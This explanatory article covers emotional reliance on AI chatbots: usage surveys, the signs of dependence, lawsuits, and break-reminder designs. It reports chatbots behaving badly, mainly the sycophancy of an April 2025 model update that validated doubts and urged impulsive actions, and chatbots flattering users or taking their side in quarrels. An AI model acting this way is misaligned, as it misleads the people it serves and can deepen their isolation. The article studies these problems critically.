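# Policies against emotional over-reliance on AI chatbots, and how reliance is measured

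## What emotional reliance on chatbots is and why it became a policy matter

Emotional reliance on an AI chatbot means turning to it for comfort, company or approval. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Most people use them for practical tasks, but some also use them for conversation. Emotional reliance covers both someone who talks over a bad day with a chatbot and then phones a friend, and someone who talks to the chatbot and has given up phoning friends. Developers and legislators have introduced measures against harmful reliance, including reminders to take a break, replies that direct users to other people or professional help, and limits on the closeness a chatbot may express.

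A hypothetical nurse moves to a new city and asks ChatGPT to tidy up her CV, then to plan a week of cheap meals, then to draft an awkward email to her supervisor. Her supervisor responds well, and she returns to ask ChatGPT whether she was right to be angry. It replies kindly and agrees with her. By winter she tells it about her day most nights after her shift, sometimes for an hour, though she never decided to confide in software. She may be sleeping better as a result, or she may have stopped returning her sister's calls.

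In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe much the same path, based on interviews with 18 Americans, some of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most first used a chatbot for work, study or planning and gradually began discussing personal matters, a change the researchers call "relational drift". "I actually don't remember how I got started," one participant said. The team recruited only people who already used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional health, so the findings cannot be used to estimate how many users experience this drift.

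### General assistants and companion chatbots

The nurse uses a general assistant, which is a chatbot like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that its maker sells for many tasks. Makers sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Many of the bills that American states considered in 2026 targeted companion chatbots. JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, argued in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that rules should not depend on this distinction, because the risks come from the language model and from design features that both kinds of product share.

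The usage figures in that report also support this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that about a third of the people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Only 5% of those seeking such support had used a product sold for companionship. In another British survey, teenagers asked about AI companions preferred ChatGPT.

A general assistant that can draft a tactful email can also console the person who has to send it, and the user types both requests into the same box. A product's label is still some indication of its risk. JCOTS cites a study of replies to adolescents in mental health emergencies in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. A law that applied only to companion chatbots would probably cover the products that behave worse but miss most of the people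 who seek emotional support from chatbots.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, uses "affective use" to mean chatbot use that involves emotional engagement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Someone who seeks support from a chatbot once, after a funeral, makes affective use of it but does not rely on it. The study found that affective use was rare across ChatGPT as a whole and concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of the voice feature. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even when that small group changes a good deal.

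*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults, and Character.AI by one in ten or fewer. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% for finding information. Roughly one in five chatbot users has therefore sought emotional support or advice from them. The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

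Pew asked whether people *ever* use chatbots this way, so someone who did so once on a bad evening is counted the same as someone who does so every night. The result measures affective use, but it doesn't show how many of the 10% rely on a chatbot or how many of those who do come to harm.

### What invites reliance

Most users put constant availability first when they explain why they turn to chatbots. A chatbot answers at three in the morning, does not tire and needs nothing in return. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed used one at hours when a therapist was unavailable, after they could no longer pay for therapy, or because they did not want to be the friend who always has problems. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps in other support rather than replacing it. Heavy use that looks like excessive attachment may therefore come from someone with few other sources of support.

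Conversations between people also end because somebody has to leave. A chatbot never has to leave, and many of its replies end with a question that invites another message. Sessions recorded in the study's diary entries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. Two participants said they ordered the chatbot to stop and got one more reply anyway.

Memory, the feature that stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, also makes chatbots more appealing. Users don't have to keep explaining their lives, and leaving becomes harder because they would have to start over with a new chatbot or a new friend. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document for a model released in 2024, warned that a system able to complete tasks and remember key details creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

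Chatbots also come across as warm because they write in the first person, express sympathy and keep a consistent personality. Voice versions add sighs and pauses for breath. These cues affect even people who know a machine is producing them. One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues, who had created a romantic partner on ChatGPT, said his heart rate rose even though he knew he was talking to a program.

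Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. This does little damage when the user is asking about a meal plan, but when she describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot approves of her version of events, which a therapist or a candid friend might have questioned. Several participants had written standing instructions telling their chatbots not to flatter them, and said they had to keep correcting the chatbots.

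It is disputed whether companies cultivate these properties because long use is profitable. Vecchione and colleagues hold that commercial chatbots are optimized for engagement, meaning frequent and lengthy use, at the expense of well-being. OpenAI denies this in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." The interviews can show that users suspect the motive, but they are not evidence of what happens inside a company. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription doesn't earn more from each extra hour of use, though a customer who confides in a chatbot every night is presumably slow to cancel. A chatbot can also become hard to leave without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model on what users like in the moment, and users like agreement, the training will produce a model that agrees with them.

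JCOTS concedes there is only weak evidence that any one of these features causes harm across a population. Studies tend to be small or short, and several influences act at once. The features also have benefits, and participants in the interview study valued the immediacy, low cost and absence of judgment. A rule that removes warmth or availability would also take it away from people who were doing well with it.

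### From a warning to a release test

OpenAI saw a hint of emotional reliance in 2024, when it gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice mode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the work ended. The GPT-4o system card recorded a similar remark, "This is our last day together". The company called such instances seemingly benign but said they needed study over longer periods. It said people might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but also affect healthy relationships.

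That autumn OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this correlation does not show which caused which. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers got the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea went unused for months.

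An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the weakness public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In the last stage of training, a model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The resulting model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

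Before release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance. Asking users whether they like a model's replies will not reveal that the model is too eager to please them. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier.

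Meanwhile, families had gone to court. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October (Open Class Actions, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). The next prominent case involved a general assistant. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and that the company put continued engagement ahead of their son's safety. OpenAI denies responsibility and has attributed the harm to misuse of the product. On the day of the filing, it conceded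 in a post that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which are the kind that heavily reliant users have.

Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for all future model releases, alongside its older tests for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI described the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's very large weekly user base shows possible signs of heightened attachment.

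In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, so the issue could no longer be treated as only a matter of child protection. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers, who said the plaintiffs had first used the chatbot for tasks such as schoolwork, recipes and writing. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled five cases in January 2026 on confidential terms. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares many of their claims to those in the states' earlier case against Meta.

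A complaint gives only one side's account, and the claims against Character.AI were settled without being tested at trial. The deaths are also an imperfect guide to emotional reliance because they involve acute crises, while a habit like the nurse's builds up over months without any single message that would alarm anyone. But the deaths drew the attention of legislators and a public already inclined to worry about chatbots. In a June 2026 Pew survey, reported in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of US adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help.

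### Where a policy can act and how to check it

A policy can act in three places:

- The model's trained replies: a developer can teach the model how to answer a user who says that she prefers it to people.
- The product around the model: the company can add break reminders, change what the memory feature keeps or restrict features by age.
- The law: a legislature can bind every provider within its reach, and 16 US states had passed chatbot laws of some kind by the end of July 2026.

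Checking whether a measure works requires a prior decision about which signs count as harm, and then some way of observing them. Researchers and companies use four:

- Log analysis runs an automatic labeller over real conversations and counts how often signs of attachment appear.
- Questionnaires ask users about loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people, once or repeatedly.
- Randomized trials assign people by chance to different chatbots or ways of using them and compare how they fare some weeks later.
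- Reply tests give a model a set of difficult messages and grade its answers against the developer's written policy, which is how OpenAI checks for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment.

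## Where healthy reliance ends and harmful dependence begins

Reliance on a chatbot is healthy when it leaves intact or improves a person's relationships, well-being and ability to meet obligations. It becomes harmful dependence when it displaces other people, impairs daily life or continues even though the user wants to stop. Chatbot companies see little of their users' lives, so researchers and companies use indirect signs. Seven signs come up repeatedly, but none is reliable enough to use alone.

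### Seven signs and where they fail

How much someone uses a chatbot is the easiest sign of dependence to record, because the company already has the timestamps, but it is also the weakest. A novelist may work on dialogue with a chatbot for five hours a day without relying on it emotionally. A man who uses one for twenty minutes a night may have stopped talking to his wife about anything important.

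Exclusivity means that the chatbot is someone's only confidant, or the only one they fully trust. It isn't always a sign of harmful dependence. A gay teenager in a hostile town may have come out only to a chatbot and still have plenty of friends for everything else. The absence of exclusivity isn't reassuring either, because someone who divides his evenings among three companion characters may have no human company at all.

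Displacement, the movement of time or trust from other people to the chatbot, comes closer to harm. But some relationships deserve less time and trust. A woman who confides in a chatbot rather than in a partner who belittles her has probably gained. If a user's friends drifted away before the user started talking to the chatbot, it displaced nobody, but an observer who looks only at the present can't distinguish this user from one whose friends were displaced.

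Failing to meet responsibilities, such as by missing shifts or leaving coursework unfinished, is serious whatever the cause, but the cause is often unclear. Depression can keep someone off work and also keep them up at night with a chatbot, and taking the chatbot away would not get them back to work. This sign of dependence hardly applies to retired people, who have fewer responsibilities to neglect.

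Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is an ambiguous sign of harmful dependence, because people also feel it when a good therapist goes on leave. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their grief shows that the bond mattered to them, and it may also have been doing them good.

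Failed attempts to stop are stronger evidence of harmful dependence, because the user has set the standard. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled an app five times can tell without a psychologist that something is wrong. Still, a failed attempt isn't proof of harm, since a man may try to quit only because a colleague laughed at him, and go back because his evenings were better with the app. This measure also misses users who have lost a great deal but never want to stop.

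The last candidate is the user's own judgment. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives weight to whether a person would endorse the reliance on reflection. This test works well for the man whose colleague laughed, since on a calm day he would choose to keep the chatbot. It also lets people differ in how much company they want and from whom.

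A chatbot can influence the judgement on which the test depends. A woman whose chatbot has agreed for a year that her friends are selfish may sincerely believe she was right to drop them. Shame can have the opposite effect, leading people to disown a habit that does them no harm. A fair version of the test would probably require some time away from the chatbot and a conversation with somebody who knew the user before they started using it, so no company could run it from chat logs alone.

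### What one conversation can reveal

Under OpenAI's definition, a user must be exclusively attached to the chatbot and must have lost relationships, lost well-being or neglected duties. The phrase "at the expense of" means that the attachment must have caused the loss. An isolated person with a strong attachment does not meet the definition if nothing has got worse.

OpenAI illustrates the concern with a user who tells ChatGPT that he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. That preference alone doesn't show whether he has friends, sees them less than he did a year ago, or had just had a bad time at a party.

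Other messages are more informative, such as when a user writes that she skipped a shift to keep talking, or that she has tried to delete the app and couldn't. A single conversation can contain an explicit report of almost any of the seven signs, and it shows the hour and length of the session. But it can't show a trend, it gives only the user's side, and some of it may be fiction. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted solely of storytelling, where a declaration of love comes from a character.

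OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". This wording covers the attachment in the company's definition but not the loss, so the figure may include people who are attached and doing well. It also misses anyone who has given up a great deal for the chatbot without mentioning it in their chats.

### The addiction model and the Drexel study

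Psychologists who study gaming and social media have a ready-made way of combining such signs. Griffiths' model of behavioural addiction has six components:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and routines.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to feel better or to escape.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad without it.
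- Conflict: it clashes with other people, with duties or with the person's own wishes.
- Relapse: the person quits and then returns to it.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), a Drexel University study, applied the model to teenagers who used Character.AI. The researchers searched the service's Reddit forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing terms such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts whose writers appeared to be between 13 and 17, then removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 318 posts from 291 accounts.

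Conflict was the most common component. In 60 posts (18.9%) the writer was frustrated at being unable to cut down, and in 40 (12.6%) the writer put Character.AI ahead of everything else. One writer had skipped classes to use it. Under salience, 43 posts described attachment to a character and 24 described lost or neglected relationships. Fifteen posts described a relapse. Under tolerance, 13 posts described casual use that grew, and five described needing more time or deeper engagement to stay satisfied. In 13 posts the writer said the chatbot improved their mood.

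These shares don't represent teenagers in general, or even those on Character.AI. The researchers searched for words that people use when they are worried about a habit, so it is unsurprising that this worry was the most common sign. Contented users have little reason to write such posts. Each sign was also counted separately, so the counts don't show how many writers had all six components. The posts do show that some teenagers recognise the pattern in themselves, describe specific losses and want help.

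The posts also suggest that the chatbot did not always start the trouble. Those that explained why the writer had begun using it mentioned coping with stress (39 posts) and loneliness (24) more often than creativity (10) or boredom (8). In 18 posts, the writer used the chatbot less after finding friends, a partner or other priorities, which suggests that those teenagers had relied on it more as a stopgap than as an addiction.

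The term "addiction" covers more than emotional reliance. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on Reddit discussions, distinguishes escapist roleplays, pseudosocial companions and "epistemic rabbit holes". Only the companion type clearly involves emotional reliance. Someone can show every sign of compulsive use without ever asking the chatbot for comfort.

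#### Does the model turn attachment into illness?

Critics object that the six components also describe much ordinary love. A woman with a new boyfriend thinks about him all day, cheers up when he calls and wants to see more of him. She misses him when he travels, argues with her mother about him and takes him back after a break-up. She shows all six components, but nobody would say she needs treatment. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, noting that scholars have criticised existing scales for borrowing from models of substance abuse, and that heavy engagement is harmful only if it causes distress or impairment. They avoid the word "addict" and concede that the model may have oversimplified what the teenagers felt.

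The label "addiction" can also do harm. Eighteen posts expressed shame, and some writers hid their use because they expected people to judge them. One teenager asked whether spending a lot of time on the site was really bad if it brought joy. Telling him he has an addiction could make him more secretive without making him less lonely.

Defenders of the model can reply that most of these writers themselves complained of losing sleep, neglecting friends and failing to stop. If adults refuse to talk about addiction for fear of insulting people with healthy attachments, teenagers who ask how to quit may find that nobody takes them seriously.

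The reply works for conflict and relapse, which concern losses and thwarted wishes. It is weak for salience and mood modification, which any absorbing friendship would also produce. A score that gives all six components equal weight will count some happy people as ill, and the dependence scales built on the same components share this weakness.

### Separating how people rely from what happens to them

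Nguyen and colleagues list behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance separately from harms. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The first list has 14 behaviours, compiled from 44 publications. The second has 35 harms to the individual, to particular relationships or to the person's wider social life, compiled from 69 publications. The behaviours don't count as harms, and harm can occur without any of them.

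They then applied both lists to 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five people labelled each transcript message by message. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 transcripts (10.5%). At least 60 transcripts therefore contained an overreliance behaviour but no visible harm.

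The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. More than three-fifths of all instances were users telling the chatbot about their private lives or treating it as a genuine companion, which is what people use companion chatbots for. The behaviours closest to harmful dependence hardly appeared. Users indicated five times that they needed other people less, and once that they couldn't stop.

That scarcity may reflect the limits of the data more than the users' behaviour. Only 63 participants supplied usable timestamps, and half of their histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show a relapse. The researchers say that detecting compulsive return and displacement would require evidence from across sessions or from users' offline lives, and the classifiers they tested missed both behaviours entirely.

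The two lists also overlap more than intended. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour, while "dependency" and "attachment" are listed as harms, so a finding that they occur together is partly true by definition. Other entries record distress that a better reply might have prevented. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking about his name. He was understandably upset, but that is poor evidence that he relied on the chatbot too much.

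Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted people instead of messages. They reanalysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used text-based AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom named a general assistant as their companion. The method, latent profile analysis, looks for groups of respondents who answer in similar patterns. The researchers used five measures:

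- how far practical usefulness motivated the person
- how enriching the exchanges felt
- how much in step with the AI the person felt
- whether the person thought that the AI could have feelings
- how far the person felt that the AI overlapped with the self

The table lists the five groups that emerged, from the most detached to the closest, with their average scores on a seven-point scale. "Relatedness" is the sense of closeness and care a person gets from using the AI.

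| Group | Share of sample | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The last group was close to the chatbot but the least lonely, which suggests that such closeness is not in itself a mark of isolation. Even its members did not firmly believe that the AI could feel. After the researchers controlled for group membership, weekly hours had no statistically significant association with either outcome, though the link with loneliness narrowly missed the usual threshold.

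The study can't show that closeness is good for people, because everyone answered only once and contented people may simply form warmer bonds. Group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, and the closest group had about 30 people. It explained 34% of the variation in relatedness, but the groups were partly defined by closeness to the AI, so that result is less impressive. The survey didn't measure neglected duties or the wish to stop, so someone in the closest group could be harmfully dependent without the data showing it. An earlier typology by Liu and colleagues, which Sahandi and Banks list, did include problematic use. Its groups include "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light", which suggests that dependence, loneliness and amount of use don't reliably go together.

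### Attachment to something a company owns

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attachment, intimacy and affection towards an AI can be meaningful without undermining anyone's well-being. They warn that a list of suspect behaviours can contain unstated assumptions about how people ought to seek support, and that this matters most for people who have few other sources of it. A mistaken intervention can also do harm if it interrupts a relationship that was helping someone. They therefore want stronger evidence before a more intrusive response.

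A more sceptical view holds that any attachment to a company's product leaves the user exposed, even when every conversation goes well. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) doesn't draw so broad a conclusion, but it describes how other people's decisions about model updates, subscription prices, content rules and the company's engagement targets shape the user's relationship with the chatbot. The user may never learn of these decisions and may notice only that her companion has become colder. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

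A company can change a chatbot's character overnight, and users have little say in the decision. Human attachments are risky too, since friends move away and spouses die, but a friend doesn't usually change that suddenly because of a business decision. How badly the change hurts probably depends less on the strength of the attachment than on who else is in the person's life. Someone with a sister and two close friends can recover from losing a beloved chatbot, but a person with nobody else loses all their company at once.

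People who are attached to a chatbot can be hurt when the company alters or withdraws it. This is a stronger reason to regulate how companies make those changes than to discourage the attachment, because the people most at risk are often those who would have the least support without the chatbot.

### Three people, seven signs

Three invented cases show how much the signs can conflict. A 74-year-old widower chats with an assistant for an hour each evening, mostly about his garden and his late wife. He has lunch with his daughter on Sundays and bowls on Thursdays. A 20-year-old student has dropped her friends since she began talking to a companion character, which took her side in every quarrel. A 45-year-old man with a severe chronic illness cannot leave his flat. He lost touch with his friends years before he tried a chatbot, and now he speaks only to the chatbot and a carer who comes twice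 a week.

| Sign | Widower | Student | Disabled man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | One hour a day | Four hours a day | Six hours a day |
| Exclusivity | No | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |
| Displacement | None | Her friends | None, since they had already gone |
| Impairment of duties | None, though he has few | Some missed seminars | None |
| Distress when unavailable | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
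| Failed attempts to stop | Never tried | Never tried | One |
| Endorsement on reflection | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes, but he would prefer visitors |

The widower's reliance is easy to classify as healthy because he hasn't cut back on anything else in his life to make time for the chatbot. The company could easily misjudge him from its logs, which would show a bereaved man talking to a machine about his wife every night of the year. If he began to cancel the Sunday lunches, the classification would change, and his daughter would know long before the company did.

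By most measures the disabled man looks worse than the student. He uses the chatbot more and suffers more when it fails. He tried to quit after reading an article about AI dependence, but went back after four days because the silence was unbearable. Under the addiction model, he shows salience, mood modification, withdrawal and relapse. But he has lost nothing by using the chatbot, so he meets the first half of OpenAI's definition but not the second. He tried to quit to live up to somebody else's idea of a healthy life, so his one relapse is weak evidence that he wants to stop.

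The student is the clearest case of harmful dependence because she has lost her friends and some of her education. A classifier might still miss her, because her chats are cheerful and she never says that she needs the character. The only strong evidence that her reliance is healthy is her own endorsement of it. She may be right that her friends were unkind, but she has checked that belief mainly with a chatbot that agrees with her. A former friend's account would help settle the question, as would asking her again after a month without the character. Without either, her missed seminars and how quickly she dropped everyone are stronger evidence than her saying that she is happy.

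The disabled man approves of relying on the chatbot given that nobody visits him, and he would give up much of that reliance for regular visitors. Advice to see more people would be useless to him and possibly cruel. Similarly, in the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The disabled man is also the most exposed of the three to a price rise or a shutdown. More visits would reduce that risk, and so would fair warning from the provider before it changed anything.

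## Break reminders and notices that the chatbot is not human

A break reminder suggests that the user pause after a set time or amount of use. A company can time a session without reading the conversation, so reminders are cheap to build and easy to write into law. Companies often pair the reminder with a notice that the chatbot is a machine, but neither message changes how the chatbot replies.

ChatGPT began showing break reminders on 4 August 2025. A picture in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI said the reminders would appear during "long sessions" and that it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared. It did not publish how long a session had to be to trigger one.

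### What the timer counts

Time is the obvious trigger for a break reminder, but time spent using a chatbot is hard to define. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Copilot now reminds you to take a break from AI* (2026) describes one case. The writer had kept Microsoft's chatbot open in a browser tab for hours during research, switching between tabs and typing a prompt every 10 or 15 minutes, when a pop-up suggested a break. The writer guessed that Copilot had counted all the hours the tab was open as continuous use.

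The writer was sending four to six messages an hour at that pace, so a reminder based on message count would probably not have appeared. Counting messages has a different fault, because someone who types one long account of a terrible day sends far fewer messages than a teenager trading one-line jokes with a character.

Character.AI introduced a notice for all users after one hour, but two TechRadar articles differ on what counts toward that hour. *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes it as an hour on the platform, while *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes it as an hour of talking to a chatbot. Only the first description would include time spent browsing for a new character.

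OpenAI times its reminders for teenagers over a rolling window. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), which OpenAI posted in July, announced more frequent reminders for them, and in August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for users under 18. The reminder in that version appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Suppose a girl chats for 50 minutes, has dinner for 40 and chats for another 40. She gets the reminder because she has used ChatGPT for 90 minutes in a little over two hours, although neither sitting lasted an hour. If she instead chats for 80 minutes after school and 80 minutes before bed, with a long gap between, she gets no reminder despite using it for longer.

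A daily total would catch both patterns. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude in July 2026. Users set how much time with Claude should pass in a day before they get a reminder, and the count covers the web, desktop and mobile versions, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. The feature is optional, so people who never open that part of the settings get no reminders.

Dismissing a break reminder is better evidence of over-reliance when the user, rather than the company, chose the time limit. A man who sets a reminder for 45 minutes and dismisses it every night for a month may have picked the number carelessly, but he may also be failing to keep a resolution. Failed attempts to stop are better evidence of harmful dependence than hours of use. If he were dismissing a one-hour notice set by the company, that would show only that he disagreed with the company's limit.

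### Getting past the notice

The table compares the designs as companies announced them or users encountered them.

| Product | Trigger | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general version | A "long session" of unpublished length | Choose "Keep chatting" |
| ChatGPT for Teens | 90 minutes within three hours | Carry on |
| Claude | A daily total chosen by the user | Stop, snooze or dismiss |
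| Copilot | Unknown | Dismiss |
| Character.AI, all users | One hour | Carry on |
| Character.AI, under 18 | Two hours a day | Wait until the next day |

Google may add a similar notice to Gemini. In January 2026, a test version of its Android app included a notice suggesting a short break, according to Ferra.ru's *ИИ Google Gemini в Android начнёт советовать «отлипнуть» от него* (2026), but the interval was unknown.

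Almost all of these reminders let the user continue at once. That is a reasonable default for adults, since the company usually can't tell whether someone is using the chatbot compulsively or for a practical task. But the choice of buttons matters. ChatGPT's original reminder had no button labeled "stop", and a user who clicks "This was helpful" has rated the notice and may well go on chatting. Copilot's pop-up was misunderstood. The writer at first took it for a hint that a usage limit was near, and carried on after five minutes when no limit appeared.

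Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, a hard limit during which the teenager cannot use the service. Whether the limit works depends on the family. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, quiet hours are off by default, and a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent is then notified. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, is sceptical of such controls. In its experience, mainly with social media, most families get no benefit from them because parents find the settings confusing or never turn them on. Claude also has a quiet hours setting, but it shows only a notice with a "Continue" button.

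Character.AI went furthest, barring users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters from 25 November 2025. In October it had announced a cap of two hours' chat a day for them, which Fortune reported it would reduce over the following weeks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, still lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, who can use the service for things like making videos and stories.

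Hard limits reduce time on the service that imposes them, unless users lie about their age. Their effect on total time with chatbots is less certain, because a teenager locked out of one app can open another.

### Do reminders change anything?

OpenAI's announcement of the reminder contains no figures on its effect. Neither do the company's two later posts on teenagers, although both cite promising early results for Study Mode, a tutoring feature. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), which launched Anthropic's version, contains no such figures either. Common Sense Media had not yet tested ChatGPT for Teens when it commented on the launch. The companies' announcements give no reason to assume that reminders work, though this does not mean that they fail.

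A company could fairly easily test whether break reminders lead people to end their sessions, because it already controls who sees them. It would have to compare sessions with the reminder to similar sessions without it, since some people were about to leave anyway. Suppose ChatGPT shows the reminder in 1,000 long sessions and 80 end within five minutes, compared with 60 of 1,000 similar sessions without it. The reminder would then account for only 20 departures, or 2% of sessions rather than 8%.

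Even those 20 people may return within half an hour. A better trial would assign users, rather than sessions, to get reminders or not for several weeks and compare their total time. It would include everyone who reached the threshold, even those who ignored the notice, because people who click "This was helpful" probably found it easiest to stop. Researchers would also ask users about their sleep, their friendships and whether they want to cut down, since a lonely person who spends ten minutes less a day with a chatbot and ten minutes more doing nothing is no better off.

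Data on return visits could mislead a company about whether its break reminders help. In the post that introduced its reminder, OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Someone who takes the suggested break at midnight and comes back the next evening counts as a returning user, but so does someone who keeps coming back despite trying for weeks to stop. Return visits therefore can't show whether a reminder helped, and a company that values them has little commercial reason to avoid a reminder that only shortens a session.

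Pop-up messages in gambling and screen-time prompts on phones are the measures most similar to these notices, but evidence about them would apply only partly to chatbots. A gambling message can tell a player how much money he has lost, and it can appear between rounds, when it interrupts nothing. A chatbot reminder has no such loss to report, and it may appear while a user is describing a miscarriage, which would be a bad time to stop. Prompts on video apps interrupt use that is closer to idle habit. A finding that they reduce viewing time would make it more plausible that chatbot reminders reduce chatting time, but it would be weak evidence about their effect on loneliness or dependence.

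### How many people a timer reaches

In the month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest participant averaged 27.65 minutes a day with ChatGPT. The thresholds in use are far above that:

| Threshold | Multiple of the heaviest participant's daily average |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2.2 |
| 90 minutes | 3.3 |
| 120 minutes | 4.3 |
| 180 minutes | 6.5 |

If this participant spread the time evenly, none of these timers would have gone off. The people who used ChatGPT most in the study had the worst average outcomes, whatever the cause, so many of the people a reminder is supposed to help could be well below the threshold.

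However, an average can hide long sessions. The participant who averaged 27.65 minutes a day spent about 194 minutes a week, which could have been a single sitting of more than three hours. The participants were also paid volunteers and don't represent the heaviest real users. Vecchione and colleagues recorded some diary sessions that lasted four hours. Timers reach some people, but the study gives good reason to doubt that they reach most of those at risk.

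Timed break reminders reach a mixed group of people. A novelist working on dialogue will get one, as will someone who leaves Copilot open beside a spreadsheet, but a husband who uses a chatbot for twenty minutes a night will not. A woman who checks in with a companion character for three minutes, thirty times a day, won't get one either if the timer resets whenever she closes the app. A daily total would record her 90 minutes but would not distinguish them from 90 minutes of French practice.

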